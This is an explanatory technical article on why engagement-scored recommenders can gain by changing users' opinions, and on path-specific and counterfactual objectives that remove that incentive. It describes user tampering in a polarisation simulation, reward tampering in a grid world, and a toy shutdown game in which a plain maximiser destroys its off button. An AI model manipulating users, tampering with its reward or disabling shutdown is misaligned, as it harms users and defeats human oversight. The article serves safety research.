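# Path-specific and counterfactual objectives that remove incentives to influence users

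## Why a system scored on user responses can gain by changing its users

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, articles or products a person sees next. Companies usually score these systems on user responses such as clicks, likes, ratings and time spent. These responses depend on what a user prefers, believes and feels, all of which recommendations can alter. So besides finding content that suits a user, a system can raise its score by changing the user to respond more favorably to the content available.

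Path-specific and counterfactual objectives are proposals for ensuring that a system gains nothing by changing its users. They score each action as if the user's preferences or beliefs had developed without the system's influence. Much of the theory dates from 2019 to 2022 and comes from researchers at DeepMind and at Oxford, Berkeley and a few other universities. Recommender systems are the standard example, but the mathematics applies to any system whose score depends on something it can alter.

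Stating the incentive precisely requires a model of recommendation as a sequence of choices and a notation for what would have happened otherwise.

### Recommendation as a sequence of choices

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) models recommendation as a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a total reward). The *state* is what the system has on record, such as counts of the user's clicks in each of several content categories over the last hour, six hours and day. The *action* is the item or bundle of items it shows. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* is a number computed from observable engagement, such as a click or a like.

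A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses an action from what it has observed, and the *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards add up. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

$$\mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. A system with a horizon of one step is called myopic: only the next response matters to its score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend away from myopic systems and toward ones that optimise long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning.

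Click counts are a poor description of the state, as Kasirzadeh and Evans show with the example of Alice and Bob, two students who have just joined a platform. Each has seen the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all three, so the system's records for them are identical. But Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the platform then shows both of them an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to open it. A state should contain whatever is needed to predict the next step, and these records leave out why each student clicked.

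The user state consists of the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how a user responds. Carroll and colleagues write the preferences as a vector $u_t$ and the chosen item as a vector $x_t$, with engagement equal to their product $u_t^T x_t$. The list of items on screen affects both the current choice and the next user state. Because of this second effect, a system can raise engagement by changing the user state as well as by fitting its recommendations to the existing one.

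Many common algorithms assume that users' preferences are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives two examples. Matrix factorisation assumes that a table of every user's liking for every item stays constant over time, and the contextual bandit algorithm models ratings as a noisy function of a fixed preference vector. Users still change in response to what they see, so such an algorithm can influence them, but it doesn't count the later clicks gained by changing them when it chooses what to show, whereas a long-horizon learner does.

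### The argument that some users are worth more than others

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. To maximise clicks, he writes, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like. It is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on, and Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

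A system scored on user responses can score higher when its users are more predictable. Suppose a screen shows two equally prominent items, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0. In a standard model of noisy choice, the user picks the better item with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$, where β measures how consistently the user follows their own preferences. This probability is 73% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 4. Carroll and colleagues built their simulated users so that β peaks in two regions of preference space, at 1 in one and at 4 in the other, so the system can raise its score by moving users into those regions.

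Predictability is only one reason a system can gain by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform may also have more content for some tastes than for others, and that a strong taste for one kind of content brings more engagement than a weak one. The argument requires only that some user states yield more reward than others and that the system's actions can bring those states about.

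The rest of this section uses a toy example with invented numbers. A user has mild political opinions. On the first day, the system shows either an ordinary post, which the user clicks with probability 0.5, or a polarising post, which the user clicks with probability 0.4. The ordinary post leaves the user's opinions mild, while the polarising post makes them strong. On the second day, the system shows the best post it has for the user's current opinions. The user clicks this post with probability 0.5 if their opinions are mild and 0.8 if they are strong.

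A myopic system shows the ordinary post because it yields 0.5 expected clicks that day, while the polarising post yields 0.4. Over two days the ordinary post yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks and the polarising post yields 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so a system that maximises clicks over both days polarises the user. Doing so loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first day and gains 0.3 on the second, so with discounting it is still the better choice whenever the discount factor γ is above one third. If the user keeps the new opinions, the totals over ten days are 5.0 for the ordinary post and 7.6 for the polarising post.

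This conditional argument is hard to fault, but whether real recommenders work this way is a separate question. In response to Russell's passage, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* asked for evidence, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

Evidence that users drift toward extreme content would not show that Russell's mechanism is at work either, because extreme content that people click on immediately would produce the same drift without it. If the polarising post in the toy case got 0.6 clicks on the first day, the myopic system would show it too, and the user would end up with strong opinions although no part of the system's score came from changing the user. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*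 (2022) sets out a separate measurement problem. When an algorithm keeps retraining on its users and its predictions improve, it is difficult to know whether the algorithm has learned about the users, whether the users have changed, or whether the algorithm has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

### Leaving preferences out of the reward

A system can have an incentive to change users' opinions even if nobody asked it to and its reward never mentions opinions. In the toy case, the reward counts only clicks. The user's opinions come in through the transitions, because they help determine tomorrow's clicks, which the reward also counts.

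Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a system can have an incentive to influence a user's state even when its reward function does not depend on that state, because the state interacts with parts of the world that the reward does depend on. In an extreme case described by Carroll and colleagues, a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as the person stayed engaged. When the reward omits preferences, changing them is neither rewarded nor penalized in itself, so the system is free to change them whenever that increases clicks.

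Putting users' preferences into the reward is not much better, because someone would have to specify which preferences users should have. Farquhar and colleagues call that an unenviable task, and for political beliefs, even trying may be unethical.

### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

If the reward can neither ignore the user's opinions nor rank them, we would like to separate the clicks a post gets because it is good from the clicks it gets by changing the reader. This requires comparing what happened with something that never happens, a comparison that structural causal models can describe. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these models, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies them to this exact example.

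Call the posts shown *D*, the user's opinion *O* and the clicks *U*. A structural causal model confines all chance to background variables, written ε, which are independent of one another. Every other variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own background variable:

$$O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U)$$

We can think of a single value of ε as one particular user on one particular day. Once ε and the posts are fixed, so is everything else, so we can ask about *the same user* under different posts rather than about another, similar user.

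An intervention, written do(*D* = *d*), replaces the function that normally determines the posts with the constant *d* and leaves all the other functions unchanged. The resulting opinion is $O_d$. Intervening differs from observing because people who see political posts may already have been interested in politics, so their observed opinions reflect that interest as well as the posts. The do-operator removes the link from the user's history to the posts, which isolates the posts' effect.

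The whole theory rests on a nested counterfactual, $U_{O_d}$, which is the clicks the user would give on the posts actually shown if they held the opinion that some other posts *d* would have produced. We compute it by running the model twice with the same ε. In the first run, we use posts *d* and keep only the resulting opinion. In the second, we use the actual posts, fix the opinion at the value from the first run, and record the clicks. In symbols, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$.

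*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example. Putting a lecture online affects students' test results directly, and also indirectly by changing attendance. One can ask how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. No simple experiment could test this, but the model gives a definite answer.

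In the toy case, suppose the system shows the polarising post and *d* is the ordinary one. The actual total is 1.2. The nested counterfactual keeps the 0.4 from the polarising post on the first day but gives the user mild opinions on the second, so its total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. No choice of posts produces this total, because the system can only reach 1.0 or 1.2.

### Causal influence diagrams

A structural causal model describes a world in which every variable already has its function. For a system whose policy is still undecided, one function has to stay blank. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes are a system's decisions (drawn as rectangles), others are what it is scored on (diamonds or octagons), and the rest are ordinary variables (circles). An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Arrows pointing into a decision have a special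 role and show what the system can observe when it chooses. The example needs only three nodes:

```
posts shown (D) ---> user's opinion (O) ---> clicks (U)
       |                                         ^
       +-----------------------------------------+
```

The lower arrow is there because a post can earn a click by being interesting, whatever it does to anyone's opinions.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from the model. The graph records which variables depend on which, and a model adds the functions and probabilities, such as the 0.4 and 0.8 above. Many models share this graph, and the graph alone can rule out some incentives.

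### The instrumental control incentive

A system would use its decision to control some variable *X* only if controlling *X* is both useful and possible. An older concept, value of control, covers only usefulness. A variable has value of control if a decision-maker could gain from being allowed to set it at will. Carey and colleagues observe that, by this test, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no means of doing so. Similarly, a recommender would score better if its users had arrived with more convenient opinions, but no post can change the opinions people had before they saw it.

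Everitt and colleagues therefore define the *instrumental control incentive* with the nested counterfactual, which takes in both requirements. In words, a system has such an incentive over *X* when the effect of its decision on *X* makes a difference to its score. Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X* in a given decision context if, for all optimal policies π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D]$$

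Here *U* is the total score and $pa^D$ is what the system has observed when it decides. The formula leaves implicit whether the two sides must differ for every decision *d* or only for some. The 2020 version by Carey and colleagues requires that, for every optimal policy, they differ for some alternative decision *d* in some context that can actually arise.

In the toy case, the optimal policy shows the polarising post and scores 1.2. The same policy would score 0.9 if the user's opinions were those the ordinary post would have produced. Because the scores differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. The difference of 0.3 is the part of the polarising post's advantage that comes from changing those opinions. Statisticians call this a natural indirect effect.

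The inequality can also hold when the system does better by leaving the user's opinions mild. Suppose strong opinions drive people off the platform, so the probability of a click on the second day is only 0.2. The best policy is then to show the ordinary post, for a total of 1.0. If the user instead had the opinions that the polarising post would have caused, the total would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The totals differ, so there is still an instrumental control incentive. Such incentives therefore include more than incentives to manipulate, and their direction depends on the click probabilities.

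The definition excludes side effects, which are changes the system causes without gaining score through them. There is no incentive over a variable that does not affect the score, even if every optimal policy shifts it in the same direction. The definition also does not require the system to observe or represent the user's opinions. The toy system observes nothing before it picks the first post. If polarising posts are followed by more clicks, trial and error will favour the polarising post, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to an opinion.

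### Reading the incentive off the graph

Computing nested counterfactuals for real users is difficult, but Everitt and colleagues prove a result that allows a much easier check. A causal influence diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a score node that passes through *X*.

To prove this, first suppose that no path runs from the decision through *X* to the score. Then either the decision cannot affect *X*, so $X_d$ equals *X* for every *d*, or *X* cannot affect the score. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals *U*, and there is no incentive. Now suppose there is such a path, and build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The score then equals the decision. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and scores 1, but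 with *d* = 0 the nested counterfactual is 0. Because these values differ, at least one model with this graph has the incentive.

The three-node diagram has a path from posts to opinion to clicks, so by this criterion it admits an incentive over the user's opinion. It also admits an incentive over clicks, which the designers welcome because it is why the system delivers content people want. The criterion does not separate welcome incentives from unwelcome ones, so whoever reads the diagram has to make that judgement.

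The theorem covers a single decision, but real recommenders make many in a row. The usual solution is to treat the choice of the whole policy as one decision, or to fix in advance how the system will act at later steps and analyse only the current one. With a longer horizon, there are more paths from that decision to reward. *MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, uses the same criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every state and reward from the current step to the last. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram of recommendation, one of these paths runs from today's recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to the click record two steps later, and then to a reward.

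### A path makes the incentive possible

In the theorem, a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive, though others may not. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), includes the word "possibly" in the corresponding line. The absence of a path rules out the incentive in every model with that graph, while the presence of one is only a reason to look further.

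Another variant of the toy case shows that a path from posts through opinions to clicks can exist without an incentive to change opinions. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user. Strong opinions raise the probability of a second-day click to 0.8 for one kind and lower it to 0.2 for the other, and the system cannot tell them apart. On average, a user with strong opinions clicks with probability 0.5, the same as a user with mild ones. Posts still change opinions, and each user's clicks still depend on their opinions, but the expected score is the same either way, so there is no incentive. If the system has a click history that reveals each user's kind, the incentive returns, and for half the users it favours polarisation.

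Graphs also don't show the size of an incentive, so one worth a thousandth of a click looks the same as one worth three tenths. And the arrows have to be right, because a missing one can make it look as if there is no incentive when there is one. Everitt and colleagues reply that causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build a system and its objective. That seems fair for the arrows leading into the score, which the designers chose, but less so for the arrow from posts to opinions, which is a claim about how posts affect people.

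A system can have an incentive to influence its users and not act on it. The incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, and training can stop well short of one, or the system may never find the sequence of posts that raises its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat the incentive as necessary but not sufficient for a system to manipulate its users. In their simulation, the learner did find such a sequence.

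## User tampering: the definition and the simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for when a recommender changes a user's preferences or opinions to increase engagement later. They were the first to define it formally, and they produced the behaviour in a simulation. Both the definition and the simulation depend on a variable that the recommender never observes.

### The hidden user variable

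The platform's records did not show why Alice and Bob clicked, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a variable for the missing part. They write θ for a user's preferences, opinions and interests, with a number for the time step. Over three steps, the core of their causal influence diagram is:

```
recommendation    A1        A2        A3
                       ↘         ↘
hidden user       θ1   →    θ2   →    θ3
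                       ↘         ↘
click record      S1   →    S2   →    S3
                            ↓         ↓
reward                      R1        R2
```

This drawing leaves out some arrows. Each recommendation also affects the next click record directly, the system receives each record before making its next recommendation, and each reward is calculated by comparing two successive records to check whether the last item got a click.

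The arrow from A1 to θ2 is there because what people read affects what they think. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't claim to know how strong this effect is or which way it goes. The arrow from θ1 to S2 is there because a user's interests help determine their clicks. No practical redesign of the records would remove this arrow, because a system that plans ahead has to store how users responded to its recent recommendations.

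Designers want the system to work along the path A1 → S2 → R1, by showing something the user will click on. The path A1 → θ2 → S3 → R2 allows tampering.

### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

For Kasirzadeh and Evans, a path of this kind is enough for an instrumental control incentive. They say that a system has an *instrumental goal* only if influencing the variable in a particular way would increase its expected reward, which is closer to the nested-counterfactual definition of an incentive. Their two definitions are:

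- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden user variable at one or more time steps.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is some state *s* with π(*s*) ≠ π′(*s*). Here π is the policy it learned, and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect the user variable.

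In the two-day toy case, the system shows the polarising post first. If posts could not change opinions, training would favour the ordinary post, which would bring 1.0 expected clicks compared with 0.9 for the polarising one. The system exploits user tampering because its first-day choice differs from the one it would learn if opinions were fixed. In the variant where the polarising post gets 0.6 clicks on the first day, the system would show that post first in either case, so it does not exploit user tampering, even though the user still ends up with strong opinions.

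The definition also covers some behaviour that few people would call tampering. Suppose the polarising post gets 0.6 clicks on the first day, but strong opinions put people off the platform and cut second-day clicks to 0.2. The system then shows the ordinary post, because its total of 1.0 is more than 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If users could not change, the system would show the polarising post, for 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Because the two policies differ, the system meets the definition of exploiting user tampering, even though it polarises no one. Like the instrumental control incentive, the definition depends on whether a policy responds to its own influence on users, regardless of whether that influence is bad.

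Requiring only one differing state is also easy to satisfy in practice, since two runs of the same training algorithm can differ by chance in a rarely visited state.

### Tampering with transitions or with the reward

The user can be seen as the recommender's reward function, because the user's reaction determines whether a recommendation is rewarded. On this view, user tampering is a case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates reward tampering with a small grid world. An agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area and leave the rocks alone, but two tiles on the grid set how many points each diamond and each rock is worth. The highest-scoring agent uses the tiles to make diamonds and rocks worth a point each, then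 collects them all.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is different because a click is worth one point both before and after the recommender changes the user. The user is part of the environment, and θ is a hidden parameter of the transition function, which sets the probability that a click follows a given recommendation. They therefore call user tampering *transition tampering*.

Whether user tampering is distinct from reward tampering depends partly on what counts as part of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues mention Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more likes. If that is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as tampering with the reward process. They also describe tampering with the *inputs* to a reward function, where a system distorts the relationship between the state of the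 task and what the reward function observes. If a like is supposed to be evidence of useful content, getting users to like useless content seems to fit that description. Kasirzadeh and Evans contrast user tampering with tampering with the reward function itself, and that narrower contrast holds.

### Whether remedies for reward tampering carry over

The label matters because reward tampering has known remedies. Everitt and colleagues analyse four designs that leave a system with no incentive to corrupt its reward function, and list the assumptions behind each. All four require *privacy*, meaning that the parameters of the reward function, or the data from which the system learns them, must not directly affect later states. In a recommender, the hidden user variable affects the next click record at every step, so Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the remedies will not transfer.

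Checking the four designs mostly confirms this claim. Two of them are versions of one idea, in which the system evaluates possible futures with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. But a recommender's reward function is already fixed at one point per click, so these two designs don't stop the system in the toy case from polarising the user.

In another design, the system treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown and learns about it from data the user provides. Privacy is one problem with this design. Another is that a recommender changes the preferences it would be trying to learn.

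The remaining design comes much closer. It scores outcomes with the reward function the system would have had if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, which would be nearly a counterfactual objective if "reward function" were replaced with "user". It still fails as written because it applies the counterfactual reward function to *actual* outcomes, which in a recommender include clicks from the altered user. Fixing this would require scoring the clicks that the unaltered user would have given, as the nested counterfactual does when it values the polarising post at 0.9. The privacy objection therefore defeats the published designs as they stand, but it does not rule out a design that scores counterfactual clicks.

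Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the stronger conclusion that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is "either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". They argue that commercial platforms will always score recommenders at least partly on engagement, and that planning for later engagement is the whole reason to use reinforcement learning. If both are true, the path through the hidden user variable exists, and they infer that the recommender can learn to tamper.

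That last step doesn't follow, because a path makes an instrumental goal possible but doesn't guarantee one. The argument also assumes that an engagement-based score must count the altered user's clicks, but a counterfactual objective can score engagement without counting them.

### The polarisation experiment

To see whether a standard learning algorithm would find a tampering strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small environment where one was available. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each a political post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999. It observes how many posts it has shown from each type of source and how many of them the user clicked. These six counts have just under two million possible combinations.

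The hidden user variable consists of three click probabilities. Training used five simulated users, who started with these values:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, left-wing and right-wing users polarise when they see posts from the other side. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. Both groups' probabilities of clicking on other kinds of posts stay the same, and the centrist's probabilities never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped every probability at an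 arbitrary 0.75 because users who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table estimating the total future reward for every combination of record and recommendation, and adjusts the estimates by trial and error. Large platforms would need deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler version because it provably converges to the optimal policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a good, harmless policy even when a tampering policy would score higher. The guarantee is weaker here because it assumes that the record contains everything relevant to the next step, and the example of Alice and Bob shows that click records don't.

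After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the policy went through three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks helped to identify the kind of user.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users clicked on only about one in ten of them.
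3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than before.

With right-wing users, the policy did the reverse. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it recommended posts in proportion to the user's initial preferences. Retraining produced the same strategy each time, with small variations. The three phases also appeared with four users who were not part of training: an extreme left-winger, an extreme right-winger, and one "anti-centrist" on each side, who leaned to that side and had little interest in centrist posts.

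Strictly, calling this exploitation requires a comparison with π′, the policy from a world where recommendations can't change users. In a simulation, π′ is easy to obtain by setting the polarisation factor to 1 and retraining. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report doing this, and infer exploitation from the strategy itself. This is a good inference because, once the system has identified a left-wing user, a right-wing post gets 0.1 clicks and has no later benefit unless it changes the user.

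### How much the strategy gained

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline, loosely modelled on a bandit algorithm. The baseline recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then always picks the source with the highest average reward so far. It earned about as much total reward as the learned policy. They think this is more concerning, because the learner kept converging on the tampering policy even though policies without a tampering strategy did about as well.

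A rough calculation suggests that polarising the strong-left user adds less than one click in 30 recommendations. It compares the learned policy with one that does the same profiling but never shows right-wing posts, assuming that both identify the user correctly and that every polarisation factor takes its average value. If the learned policy shows seven profiling posts split evenly between left and centre, then eight right-wing posts, then fifteen left-wing ones, it gets about 11.8 clicks. The policy without right-wing posts gets about 11.0.

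The baseline gets about 11.7 clicks, but would get only 10.0 if users could not change. Around three of its ten random posts are right-wing, and those raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.40 to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance. On these figures, those recommendations account for 1.7 of its clicks, so the baseline is a poor example of a policy that does equally well without polarising anyone.

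The gain from tampering is larger for a system that already has a profile of its user. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12.0 clicks from the strong-left user, while eleven right-wing posts followed by nineteen left-wing ones would get about 14.8. Real platforms often have long histories of their users, so this experiment, in which the system must first profile the user, may understate the possible gain.

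### What the polarisation rule takes for granted

The learner found the strategy by itself, but the researchers say they designed the rule to create an effect it could use, and that the rule greatly simplifies real polarisation. The experiment shows that ordinary Q-learning, given only click counts, can learn to give up clicks now in order to change a user and get more clicks later. It can't show whether real users would respond that way.

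They based the rule on work such as *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), a field experiment on Twitter. According to *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak, 2022), conservatives in that experiment became more polarised after a month of following a bot that shared 24 messages a day from the other side, but liberals did not. The simulated rule applies equally to both sides and takes effect after a single post.

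Casas and colleagues also ran an experiment to look for the same recoil. Over twelve days, they had liberals read articles on sites such as Breitbart and conservatives read articles on sites such as Mother Jones. Policy views did not become more extreme, and neither group grew more hostile to supporters of the other party.

Tampering would look different under a different rule for how users change. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models users who drift *toward* what they are shown. Showing a left-wing post to a left-wing user then earns a likely click now and also strengthens the user's taste for more. The system needs no middle phase in which it gives up likely clicks, and a system trained on users who could not change would often show the same posts. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* also assumes this kind of drift and finds that bandit algorithms can polarise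 users when they rely more on what they have already learned and explore less. Users can therefore become just as polarised without any exploitation under the second definition.

### Deep learning and richer simulated users

The closest follow-up is a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which uses a deep Q-network and more complicated simulated users. Each user has a political belief between −1 and 1, and posts come in seven categories from far left to far right. A post near the user's belief attracts them, and a distant one repels them. Users are easier to influence once they have clicked a lot and may leave if they see too many posts they don't want.

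When Sparr rewarded the network equally for every click and penalised it when a user left, the network shifted users' beliefs only a little on average. Users gathered around two moderate positions, and fewer held extreme views at the end than at the start. The network got clicks on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 61% for a simple rule that profiled users and then showed them their favourite category.

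Sparr's click formula may explain this apparent failure to replicate. In that formula, the probability of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's belief, and hardly at all on where the belief lies. An extreme user shown extreme posts clicks about as often as a moderate user shown moderate posts, so the system has little to gain by changing anyone's beliefs. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's environment, a polarised user could click nearly twice as often as the same user did at the start.

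Sparr then trained a second network that earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, which made extreme users more valuable. It drove most users to the extremes. It first showed mildly partisan users mild posts from their own side, which increased their engagement and made them easier to influence, and then switched to extreme posts. It did worst with users near the centre, about half of whom left. The designer chose to reward clicks on extreme posts, so this is weak evidence about ordinary recommenders. But the reward didn't include users' beliefs, which the network changed as a means of getting clicks.

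Other work with deep reinforcement learning makes influencing users an explicit goal. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), the reward depends on how close simulated users' opinions are to a chosen target. Success at this task shows that a learner can steer those opinions when rewarded for doing so, but not that it would steer them when rewarded for clicks.

By 2026, simulated users had become much more elaborate. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models that have a persona and a memory, and measures how far repeated recommendation narrows what they see. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes a growing literature on opinions and polarisation among language-model agents. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual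 User Engagement Simulation* (2026) runs a recommender for ten turns against a learned model of users and compares the engagement that different policies produce.

No one appears to have directly replicated the polarisation experiment with users like these. A replication would need two training runs, one with users whose opinions can change and one with users whose opinions the experimenter resets after every recommendation. Any difference between the learned policies would then come from the system's influence on users' opinions.

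## Path-specific objectives: scoring an action without its effect on the user

If a recommender is scored on the number of clicks it would have received had it not changed its users, changing them does not raise its score. AI safety researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor worked out this idea in 2016 for an AI with an off switch, before it was applied to recommenders.

### Ignoring an effect through one channel

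In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor (2016) start from the goal of choosing the action *A* that maximises the score *U*(*C*) of the outcome *C*, while ignoring any effect the action has through a channel *B*. The channel might be a shutdown button or the program that calculates the AI's reward.

Their formula uses two copies of the action. The copy *A* affects only the channel, and the copy *A′* affects everything else:

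$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

Here *d* and *d′* are probability distributions over actions, so the AI may randomise. The AI adjusts *d′* to get the highest score while *d* stays fixed, so it can't raise its score through the channel. Olah and Taylor then require the two to match, so *d* is optimal only if no *d′* scores better than *d* when *d* determines the channel.

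One example is a game in which the AI has four possible actions. If the shutdown button stays up, the score is the number of paperclips the AI makes. If the button goes down, the score rewards shutting down instead.

| Action | Button afterwards | Score with button up | Score with button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | down | 0 | 5 |
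| Make 10 paperclips | down (a human presses it) | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | up | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the four actions' actual payoffs, 0, 5, 0 and 9, and destroys the button. Under Olah and Taylor's objective, no single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, the button stays up, and making ten paperclips would then score more. If it always makes ten paperclips, the button goes down, and shutting down would then score more.

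The only solution is for the AI to shut down half the time and make paperclips the other half. The button is then down half the time, so both actions score 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it. The AI leaves the button alone, as intended, but its real score is always zero, because the button is up whenever it shuts down and goes down whenever it makes paperclips.

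Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but finding one is hard when the AI acts repeatedly. In a ten-step version of the game, a human presses the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. Olah and Taylor suggested that the AI stop after seven paperclips half the time and after eight the other half, for a score of 5. A reader replied that if the button goes down half the time, the AI could score 6 by making eight paperclips, checking the button, and continuing only if it was still up.

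*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to the proposal, removes the circularity by dropping the requirement that the two distributions match. The AI optimises one distribution, and the other is a fixed default that determines the channel. The drawback, according to a comment on the note, is that the default may poorly predict what actually happens. If random actions would never lead a human to press the button, an AI with random actions as its default is confident that the button will stay up, and never checks it.

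Another comment describes a loophole in the note's formula, which *conditions* on the state of the button, whereas Olah and Taylor *intervene* on it. Suppose the AI buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges to press the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays up only if the ticket wins, so conditioning on the button being up makes a win look certain, and the AI has a reason to set up the scheme. Intervening to hold the button up leaves the odds of winning at one in a million.

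Olah and Taylor's formula has a different weakness, which a commenter showed with an example. Someone will press the button if a coin lands heads. The AI sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is worth α if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is worth β if it isn't. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the formula samples the button's state with even odds, independently of the coin, so if α is greater than β, the AI always makes paperclips. A recommender built this way would ignore good evidence that a user's interests had changed for the user's own reasons.

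### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to systems that act over many steps, and say more carefully which parts of the world it suits. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. Subtle means that it is hard to write a reward for, and they give five reasons why that might be so:

- Its values may have no defensible ranking, or it may be unethical to write one down. Political beliefs are the obvious case.
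- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the hardware that computes the reward, a system that alters the hardware may also remove the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading system to move the market price of an asset could amount to market manipulation.
- Designers may leave it out on purpose, to keep roles separate. Judges, for example, may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

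A state is manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it. Farquhar and colleagues count influence as deliberate when a system has an incentive to influence the state and does so, which lets them apply the test without knowing how the system works inside. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a finer distinction between intentions and instrumental control incentives. An intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. Both require a causal path from the decision through the variable to the score, so cutting that path removes both.

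Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet.

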